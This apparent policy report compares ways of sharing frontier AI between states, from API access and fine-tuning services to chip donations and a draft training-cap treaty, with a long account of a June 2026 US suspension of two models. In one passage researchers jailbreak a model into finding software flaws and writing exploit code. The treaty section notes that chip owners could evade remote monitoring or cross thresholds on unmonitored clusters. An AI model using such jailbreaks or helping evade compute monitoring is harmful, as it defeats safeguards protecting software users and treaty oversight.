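# Sharing frontier AI between states: the options between API access and raw computing power

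## What lies between using a frontier model online and owning the computing power to train one?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and most other states use them on terms that those companies and their governments set. The simplest way to share a frontier model is to keep it on its owner's machines and let others send it questions over the internet. A much larger step is to give others the computing power to train their own model. Options in between include running a copy in the user's own building and handing over a smaller model outright.

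The provider is the company or state that controls a frontier model and shares it, and the recipient is the state, public body or firm that gains access. A government that builds its tax office or hospitals around a foreign model needs continuing foreign consent, while a provider that hands over the model itself may lose all control over what happens to it. Under one possible bargain between states, a state would accept a training cap, an agreed limit on the computing power that may go into training an AI model, in return for guaranteed access to others' models. The exact terms of access would then matter more to that state, because it would have at best a weaker model of its own to fall back on.

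### Weights, training and compute

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. They set how strongly each of the model's simple processing units acts on the next, and so determine the model's output for a given input. During training, software feeds the model huge quantities of text, images and other data, and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

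Inference means running a trained model to get answers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data, such as court rulings in Amharic, to change how it behaves. It takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Training, fine-tuning and inference all use compute, which is short for computing power and covers chips and the software and data centres that make them useful.

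Running a model costs far less than training one, so it matters a great deal who holds the weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated what hardware two large downloadable models needed. The 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the newer H200 chips, which cost about $256,000. A whole civil service would need many more chips, and today's frontier models may well be larger. Even so, anyone with a readable copy of the weights, and the hardware and software to run it, avoids the cost of training, which is hundreds or thousands of times greater. They can also alter the model and copy it again.

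### One request through an API

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. For example, a health ministry might want a frontier model to summarise reports from rural clinics. It opens an account with the provider, accepts the terms of use and receives a secret key, which its software attaches to every request. The provider uses the key to identify and bill the ministry, and can cancel the key.

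*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a study in which two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote the weights of a network that steered a real tractor. When the researchers called the models on 7 November 2026, they specified the model's name, the interface, the reasoning effort and a maximum length for each answer. The maximum was 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) for OpenAI's model and up to 128,000 for Anthropic's. OpenAI's server kept the running conversation, while the researchers had to send Anthropic's the whole conversation again at each turn. The researchers chose all these settings from options the providers offered, and none of the settings changed the frontier models' own weights.

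When the ministry's request arrives, the provider's software checks the key and the account's rate limit, the number of requests it may make in a given time. A filter may screen the text for forbidden uses. The model computes its answer, and another filter may screen the answer before the ministry receives it. These filters are among the provider's safeguards, which also include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. The ministry sees only the combined result, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that hidden filters can mislead users about how well the model itself performs.

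The provider can also log the exchange. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, treats such logs as a way to trace a harm back to its origin. The provider also decides which weights a model name refers to, and when to replace or retire them. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), which draws on interviews with AI researchers about the access they needed, recommends that providers keep versions stable and make clear which model is answering. A ministry that had spent months testing a model on its own clinic reports would want the same.

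According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit it, detect and investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access and shut the model down. Toh and Jain value these powers because they protect against misuse, but they also give a recipient reason to worry about losing the service. The suspension of Claude models in June 2026 is a recent example.

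### Six things that can change hands

The options below run from the least that a provider can part with to the means of building a model.

1. With API access, the model stays on the provider's machines and the recipient gets answers over a network. If the provider closes the connection, the recipient keeps the answers it already has and nothing else.
2. A fine-tuning service takes in the recipient's training data and gives it the use of a customised model, still on the provider's machines. The service may store the changes as an adapter, a small set of added weights that works only with the base model.
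3. In a sealed on-premises deployment, the model runs in the recipient's building, on hardware set up so that the recipient cannot read the weights. The ministry's clinic reports need not leave the country.
4. Weight escrow places the weights with a third party, which releases or runs them only under agreed conditions, such as the provider cutting off service. Until one of those conditions arises, the recipient has a claim on a model and no model.
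5. A distilled model is a smaller model that a developer trains to imitate a larger one, and here the provider hands it over outright. The recipient gets weights it can read and alter, though of a weaker model.
6. Raw compute means AI chips, or rented time on them, that the recipient may use as it chooses. It might train a model, run somebody else's, or forecast the weather.

Some developers already mix these routes. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a small developer's family of models, the smallest of which, with 5 billion weights, is free to download. The 10-billion version is available by licence or API, and the 27-billion version by licence or waiting list. Organisations that pass a review may in some cases host the larger models themselves.

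Frontier models can be harder to obtain in a form that buyers can run themselves. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared cloud and in-house coding assistants in July and found that the closed models on its list, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, could not run on a firm's own hardware. For the in-house option, it used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. That model scored 51 on a general index of ability, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8.

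A dissatisfied recipient can turn to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone may download without asking a provider. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users can inspect such models, adapt them, run them where there is no reliable internet, and tune them for languages that commercial developers neglect. Each of the six options has to offer a recipient something that this free alternative does not, usually a more capable model.

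### Five questions for comparing them

Forms of access differ in what they let the recipient change. Bucknall and Trager distinguish sampling (sending prompts and collecting output), fine-tuning, inspecting the model's internals, modifying those internals, and getting background information, such as details of the training data. An ordinary API may offer only sampling. Fine-tuning is enough for a recipient that wants the model to handle Amharic better, but one that wants to know why the model behaves as it does will probably need to inspect its internals.

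The recipient's autonomy is how far it can use and change the model without the provider's continuing consent. It depends on whether the recipient has the power to make changes and whether the model keeps working if the provider objects, for example after a sanctions order, a commercial quarrel or a change of government.

Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to actors the provider did not choose or can no longer restrain. Sharing a model's weights carries the greatest proliferation risk, because a copy works as well as the original. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, and Brammer recounts that the weights leaked online within about a week. Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Sharing only a closed model's outputs still carries some risk, since others can use them to train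 an imitation.

*Can access be withdrawn?* Revocation means ending a recipient's ability to use a model after access was granted. A recipient can have some autonomy and still be exposed to revocation. For example, a sealed copy might run for ninety days without contact and then stop unless the provider renews its licence. The recipient could keep using it through a short dispute but not a long one. A provider might also keep the technical means to revoke access but promise by treaty not to use them. The recipient's security would then depend on how reliable that promise is.

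A provider can detect at least some misuse when the model runs on its own machines. Solaiman and colleagues note that locally hosted models are harder or impossible to monitor, but they also count privacy for sensitive data among the benefits of local hosting. A log of everything a foreign defence ministry has asked a model might one day expose misuse, but it is also intelligence about that ministry.

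### Earlier scales of access

Writers on AI policy have distinguished degrees of access since about 2022. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers set up "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" instead of openly distributing their systems. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. A state that wants to modify the model for its own purposes is therefore somewhat at odds with this approach from the start.

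Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed through hosted and API access to downloadable and fully open. In December 2023, after six months of interviews, surveys and working-group meetings, Brammer built on this with seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. The group judged that the risk of malicious use and the risk that developers and users ignore the rules both rise with access. Brammer acknowledges that some of these judgements rest on expert opinion where data were lacking.

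Set against the six options, the scales have a hole in the middle.

| What changes hands | Brammer, 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Levels 2 and 3 (query API, modular API) | Hosted access; API access to the model |
| Use of a fine-tuned model | No level; level 3 rules out fine-tuning | API access to fine-tuning |
| A sealed copy | No level | No level |
| Weights in escrow | No level | No level |
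| Readable weights, distilled or full-size | Levels 4 to 6 (gated download to fully open) | Three levels, from downloadable weights to fully open |
| Raw compute | Outside the scale | Outside the scale |

The provider can still revoke all access at Brammer's level 3, but at level 4 the recipient has a copy of the model, and even a strict application process does little to prevent leaks. Sealed copies and escrow are attempts to create an option between these two levels.

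Placing access on a single scale from closed to open has other faults. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, object that it suggests uses increase steadily with each step of openness, and in the same way in every field. They replace the scale with three choices: which part of the model to share, with what permissions, and with which group. They also observe that research had focused on public access and neglected groups such as governments. This gap makes the research harder to apply to sharing between states.

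A 2025 refinement by Solaiman and colleagues distinguishes what a developer makes available from what people can actually use. It divides the latter into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability, and utility, which includes whether the model handles the user's language. By that test, frontier weights are of little use to a state without data centres. Later proposals address who should decide how much access to allow. Toh and Jain want regulators to assign each system to one of three tiers, and would never let the public download systems in the top tier.

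### Resources, access or money

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, has examined AI sharing as a matter of international fairness and diplomacy. Its paper *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) separates three things a leading state or company could share. The first is resources for developing AI, namely compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. The second is access to finished systems through applications, APIs or open models. The third is money, such as a part of company profits or tax revenue. Recipients can spend money on anything, including compute or API fees, so sharing it does not determine whether they end up with development resources or access to finished systems.

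API access falls under access and raw compute under resources, but raw compute can be transferred in two different ways. Dennis and colleagues point out that a cloud provider can adjust or withdraw computing power as needed, whereas chips are physical goods that someone can buy or donate. They add that one resource may be worth little without the others, since a country with chips but few engineers will struggle to train anything.

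The middle options blur the division between access to finished systems and development resources. A fine-tuning service gives access to a finished system, but the compute and data used for tuning are development resources on GovAI's list. A sealed copy also gives access, but running it uses the recipient's own electricity and perhaps its own chips. A distilled model is a finished system that the recipient can also train further. Escrow gives the recipient nothing to use until its conditions are met. The third party then either runs the model for the recipient, which is access, or releases the weights, which the recipient can also train further.

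The overlap matters for a state considering a training cap, because the cap restricts what it may do with resources, while the compensation comes as access. Dennis and colleagues suggest that such exchanges could draw states into safety agreements by making benefits conditional on compliance, but warn that powerful states could use the same conditions to coerce weaker ones.

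## Why might neither online access nor a share of computing power be enough?

A state that relies on online access to a foreign model can lose that access whenever the provider or the provider's government decides to end it. This happened in June 2026, when a US order aimed at foreigners shut down Anthropic's two newest models for everyone, including Americans. A state can avoid that risk by running its own computers, but it would still need a frontier model to run on them, and other countries have reason to worry about what it might train.

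### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

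Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to press accounts gathered by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

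At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was an "is-informed" letter, an export-control notice to a single company. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

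Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so. Its older models kept running.

Over the following days the British government lobbied Washington for an exemption. One source said there was "zero chance" of one, and US officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely be worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. An official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026). The European Union also took its case to the White House. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among the users cut off, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with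 Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

American organisations were the first to regain access. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The approved list included more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to the Reuters story in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the government trusted vetted users more than safeguards, but a foreign ministry or hospital could not get onto such a list through good conduct.

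The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly nineteen days after the order. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US organisations. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that it was unclear whether the EU would get the model.

Fable 5 also came back slightly changed, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the US government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint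 research. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Foreign users had no part in these negotiations, although the outcome determines what service they get and how long they keep it.

### Washington's reasons and the allies' objections

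Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the users he feared but gave no evidence about them. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

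David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had reluctantly turned to export controls. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks.

Anthropic disputed the need for any of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. Its later tests supported its view of the jailbreak, since every model it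 tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review had been needed (S&P Global, 2026). A recipient should probably worry more about that answer than about who was right on the jailbreak. Even if the government judged the danger correctly, it decided in one day and gave allied users no chance to object beforehand.

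Allied politicians mostly objected to the dependence that the episode exposed. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds the practical objection that the controls also shut out allies' AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence about what the models can do while the companies keep developing them.

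Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to look for other suppliers. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, expects a similar reaction to the embargo and notes that the administration has been trying to persuade the world to adopt American AI.

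The immediate harm was probably limited. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so no hospital can have come to depend on it deeply, and users could fall back on older Claude models. The episode is good evidence of how fast online access can end, but it doesn't show how much harm this would do to a state that had spent two years building its tax system around one model.

A company's promise would not have helped much either. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that after the US tariffs of 2025, Microsoft pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend service in Europe. But a lawsuit can easily last longer than a nineteen-day suspension. A guarantee would have to bind the US government itself to prevent another suspension like the one in June.

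### What a state gets with computing power, and what it doesn't

The obvious response is for a state to own the computers. Kerry counts some 46 countries publicly funding about 135 projects for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself. RUSI's examples include a British industrial coalition that is planning a national frontier model, and Latam-GPT, a Latin American model linked to the region's first supercomputing centre.

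Compute is the most flexible thing a provider could share. With its own chips, a health ministry could run an open-weight model on its clinic reports and switch to a better model when one came out. An order like Lutnick's would not have stopped the ministry's model, because nobody in America would have been running it.

But the ministry would have only the models it could download or train, and nobody can download Mythos 5. Training a rival model takes money and experts, who are scarce everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to work at the frontier. It quotes David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute".

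Chips also have a useful life of only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, and replacements depend on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A state that owns its chips can therefore still fall behind the frontier if suppliers decline to sell it the next generation. This loss would take years instead of 90 minutes, which leaves time to negotiate or look elsewhere. Kerry argues that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone.

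Other states have different worries about sharing compute, because a recipient can run its own machines without a provider's filters or logs. It could use the same chips to summarise clinic reports and to train a model for cyberattacks, with no safeguards and no record that an outsider could check. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring, so they want inspectors on site. They estimate that monitoring built into the chips needs another two to five years of development before it could withstand a capable state.

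The danger from a given set of chips also grows with time, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a cluster that is 27 times too small to train a dangerous model today will be big enough in three years. A provider that donates chips has to judge what they could be used to do by the end of their working life, as well as on delivery.

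Slowing the connections between chips is a partial remedy. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so a provider could supply machines with slow connections that can run models well but are poorly suited to training them. The recipient would lose some of the flexibility that made compute attractive, and could still run a dangerous model that somebody else had trained.

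### A training cap and its three lines

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty to prevent this, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. No state has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist. The draft is still useful here because it gives actual numbers.

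The draft measures training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. It sets three limits.

- **10²² operations** (a 1 followed by 22 zeros). Anyone planning a training run above this must report it beforehand, along with the code and the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
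- **10²³ operations.** Parties would ban post-training above this line. Post-training means further training of a model after its main training, and the draft also applies the term to any training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- **10²⁴ operations.** Parties would ban all training above this line, apart from exceptions that the coalition might grant for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

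The middle limit exists because of open-weight models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each and had released the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it might stop people from building much further on them.

A ban at 10²⁴ operations is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in August 2025, took three times that many to train. If training methods have kept improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the limit in December 2026 would achieve roughly what 4 × 10²⁴ operations did in August 2025. The draft also restricts research into better methods to stop this gain from continuing.

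Compute would lose much of its appeal under such a cap. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. This could include a remote switch that lets the treaty's executive council disable the chips when it cannot verify compliance. The council would initially consist of the United States and China. These two governments could together turn off a smaller state's chips, so that state would still have much of the dependence on foreign governments that it bought the chips to escape.

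The cap would make the alternatives to online access worse. States that already had powerful models could keep running them, but a state without one could not train its own to match, and could modify an old open-weight model only up to the 10²³ limit. The authors think the halt might have to last for decades, so the state could depend on other countries' models for as long. The incentives they suggest for joining include security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Infrastructure alone would not have kept Fable 5 running in London in June, so a state in this position would do well to ask for a model of a specified standard and limits on when its supplier may withdraw it.

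A cap on training would also not address Washington's reason for the June order. Lutnick feared what foreign intelligence services might do with a finished model, and that risk comes from running a model rather than training it. Scher and colleagues designed their controls around training because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough that using them would bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments must control its use as well. A provider with a model like Mythos 5 would have as much reason to keep access revocable after a treaty as before.

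### Which training runs would a cap catch?

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a training run as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens of training text. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model computes its output, and in about four more when the software calculates how to adjust that weight. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the rule counts only those.

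A recipient that fine-tunes a large model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) active weights on 10⁹ (a billion) tokens, or about 750 million English words, needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about a seventeenth of the level at which monitoring begins. If it instead trains a distilled "student" model with 10¹⁰ weights on 10¹² tokens generated by a larger "teacher", it needs 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations. The student is a tenth the size of the fine-tuned model but needs a hundred times as much computation, because it is trained on a thousand times as much text.

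| Training run | Operations | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the large model | 6 × 10²⁰ | Below every line; no report |
| Student trained from scratch | 6 × 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Student built on a pre-treaty model | 6 × 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring; 60% of the post-training limit |
| Either student, if the teacher's work counts | 2.6 × 10²³ | From scratch: approval and monitoring. On a pre-treaty model: banned |

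The last row assumes the teacher has 10¹¹ active weights and writes all 10¹² tokens. Writing a token takes only the first two of the six operations per weight, so the teacher uses 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ operations, more than three times as many as the student.

On the natural reading of the draft, that share doesn't count. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" (its weights), and writing text for a student changes none of the teacher's weights. However, the definition covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and it would be odd to count the learning but not the attempts. In some kinds of distillation, the teacher also marks the student's output at every step, which makes its work hard to separate from the training. Negotiators would need to settle this in the text, since it decides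 whether the student built on an older model is legal. They would presumably leave out the computation that originally trained the teacher, because DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10²⁴ operations alone would put any student of that model over the highest line.

The coalition could block the student model without settling the question. The draft lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and a run above 10²² operations may use only approved methods. If the coalition left distillation off its list of approved methods, inspectors would have to refuse the run.

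Enforcement is weakest at about this scale. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, training the student would take about six weeks, and reaching the 10²³ limit on post-training would take about ten. A government or company could cross either threshold on half a million dollars' worth of unmonitored chips, and the coalition would have to rely on informants and intelligence to find out.

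The fine-tuning run would take the same cluster less than half a day and would be legal without a report. A recipient could use up to about 17 billion tokens before it had to report a run, so the cap leaves plenty of room to adapt a model to a country's own language, laws or clinics. But to adapt a closed frontier model, the recipient would need either the weights or a provider willing to do the fine-tuning.

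## How far can a recipient change a model through a fine-tuning service?

A ministry can use a fine-tuning service to get a model that fills in its forms correctly, follows its house style and uses its specialist vocabulary. It usually can't get a customised frontier model this way. As of late 2026, the leading American developers offer tuning mostly on older or smaller models, and OpenAI is closing its self-service platform.

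### One job, from upload to use

Suppose the health ministry wants a model that turns clinic reports in Amharic into entries for a national disease register. Its staff first write examples, each pairing a real report with the entry an expert would have made. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. If those 50 make no difference, OpenAI advises rethinking the task before collecting more. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, recommends hundreds or even thousands of examples in *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The ministry keeps some examples out of the training file and later uses them to check whether the tuned model beats the original.

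Once the ministry uploads the file, a foreign company holds medical records, unless the staff have removed the patients' details. Neither Microsoft nor Google would keep the ministry's training data in Africa. Microsoft's standard service guarantees that data stays in the region where training happens, but for OpenAI's models those regions are all in the United States and Sweden. A cheaper tier copies the data to wherever Microsoft has spare capacity. Google trains its Gemini 3 models in the United States and the European Union, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), and lets customers manage the encryption keys.

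When the ministry starts the job, software screens the file for forbidden content. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that large files take longer to screen, but a customer can reuse a file without delay once it has passed. Training then takes minutes to hours. After each full pass through the examples, the service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that stage. OpenAI and Microsoft keep the last three, so the ministry can go back to an earlier one if the model has started to memorise the examples instead of learning the general pattern.

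OpenAI next tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harmful output. If the model fails too often in any category, OpenAI refuses to run it and tells the customer which category it failed. If it passes, the ministry receives a new model name and sends requests as before. Microsoft charges by the hour to keep a tuned model ready, even when no one uses it. It takes the model offline after 15 days without a request, but the customer can redeploy it.

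### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the expert's entry. At each point in the entry, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the expert's token a probability *p*, the software records an error of −ln *p*, which is 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. OpenAI recommends the method for classification, nuanced translation, producing fixed formats and correcting failures to follow instructions. Google Cloud also recommends it for summarizing and for finding answers in a given document.

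The model learns to produce entries like the ones in the file, including any mistakes the experts made. If the examples contain only conclusions, the model gets no direct training in the reasoning behind them. Fine-tuning is also a clumsy way to teach facts that change, such as this month's drug stocks, because each change would need another fine-tuning job. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends putting current or private information in the prompt.

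A good prompt can do much of what fine-tuning does. The ministry could write out its rules, add a few sample entries and send them with every report. Fine-tuning can use far more examples than would fit in a prompt, and it makes each request shorter and cheaper. But the ministry can move a prompt to another provider in an afternoon, which it can't do with a tuned model.

Some services also train models on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Microsoft suggests this for style and tone, and for adapting a model to cultural preferences. It suits questions with no single right answer, because officials who couldn't write the ideal reply to a grieving family can often tell which of two drafts is kinder.

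Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader, which is a program or a second AI model that scores each attempt. For each clinic report, the model produces several entries, and the service scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring entries more likely. In OpenAI's example about a company's security policy, half the score depends on giving exactly the right verdict and half on another model's rating of the explanation. The ministry could grade a diagnosis and the reasons for it in the same way.

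A common version of the method compares each score with the average for the same report. If four attempts score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first attempt more likely and the last less likely. If all four score 0, the software has nothing to reinforce, so OpenAI warns that the method can't help with a task at which the model always fails. Occasional success helps only a little, because a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts and makes eight attempts at each report will succeed at least once on only about 8% of the reports.

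Reinforcement therefore mostly strengthens abilities that the base model already has. It won't teach Amharic to a model that can barely read it, and a few thousand supervised examples probably won't either. OpenAI adds that the method works best where experts agree on the answer and a guess is unlikely to be right. On a yes-or-no question, half of all random guesses are right, so the grader would often reward bad reasoning.

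The services also limit how much data a customer can use in one tuning job. OpenAI accepts at most 50,000 examples for reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft requires files under 512 megabytes, or roughly 130 million tokens of English. That is less than 1% of the 17 billion tokens a recipient could use on a large model before having to report the run under MIRI's draft treaty. Customers can train a model on more data by tuning it repeatedly, which Microsoft allows for OpenAI's models. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes the same option for Gemini.

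### What an adapter contains

Retraining every weight for every customer would be expensive, so Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which stores the changes in an adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. To process a token, the model repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers, *x*, by one of these matrices, *W*. Low-rank adaptation leaves *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product the service adds to it:

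W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67,108,864 numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, for a total of 262,144, which is 1/256 of the number in *W*.

The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, but it is much less flexible. *A* reduces the 8,192 numbers in *x* to 16, and *B* can only mix 16 fixed patterns in proportions set by those 16 numbers. The adapter's rank, here 16, is the number of independent ways it can change what the matrix does. A customer who wants more flexibility can choose a larger adapter where the provider allows it, as Google does for Gemini. A rank of 64 would make the adapter four times as large.

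Companies differ on how much this reduces quality. Microsoft reports no significant loss. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes adapters as cheaper and needing less data, but full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality. Both may be right, since a small adapter could have enough capacity to learn a ministry's house style but too little to learn a new language.

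An adapter is small enough to move easily. For a model with 100 billion weights, adapters in the same proportion throughout would contain about 400 million numbers. At two bytes each, they would take up less than a gigabyte, compared with 200 gigabytes for the base model. But the ministry couldn't do anything useful with that file alone. The tuned matrix produces *Wx* + *BAx*, and someone who has only *B* and *A* can calculate the correction *BAx* but not the result *Wx* that it corrects.

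The ministry also could not attach the adapter to an open-weight model. The other model's matrices will often be a different size, and even if the sizes match, training has given their numbers a different role. The provider could add *BA* to *W* and hand over the resulting *W′*, but that would mean giving away a complete frontier model.

So the customised model stays with the provider. Microsoft lets customers copy tuned checkpoints between regions and subscriptions, but only within their own account on Microsoft's cloud. An order like Lutnick's in June would stop both the base model and the tuned version, as would the provider's routine retirement of the base. The ministry would still have its examples, grader and test questions, which it could use to tune a replacement if somebody offered one.

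### What the leading developers offer now

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the stages in which the company is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never tuned a model, so a government that wants to begin now cannot. On 2 July it cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a fine-tuning job. The timetable gives no reason for the closure.

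The choice of models has also narrowed. OpenAI listed only GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions for supervised tuning, all from April 2025. It scheduled the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, for removal on 23 October 2026, and suggested that customers with tuned versions move to GPT-5.4 nano, which isn't on the list. It set the same date for o4-mini, the only model that customers could tune by reinforcement learning.

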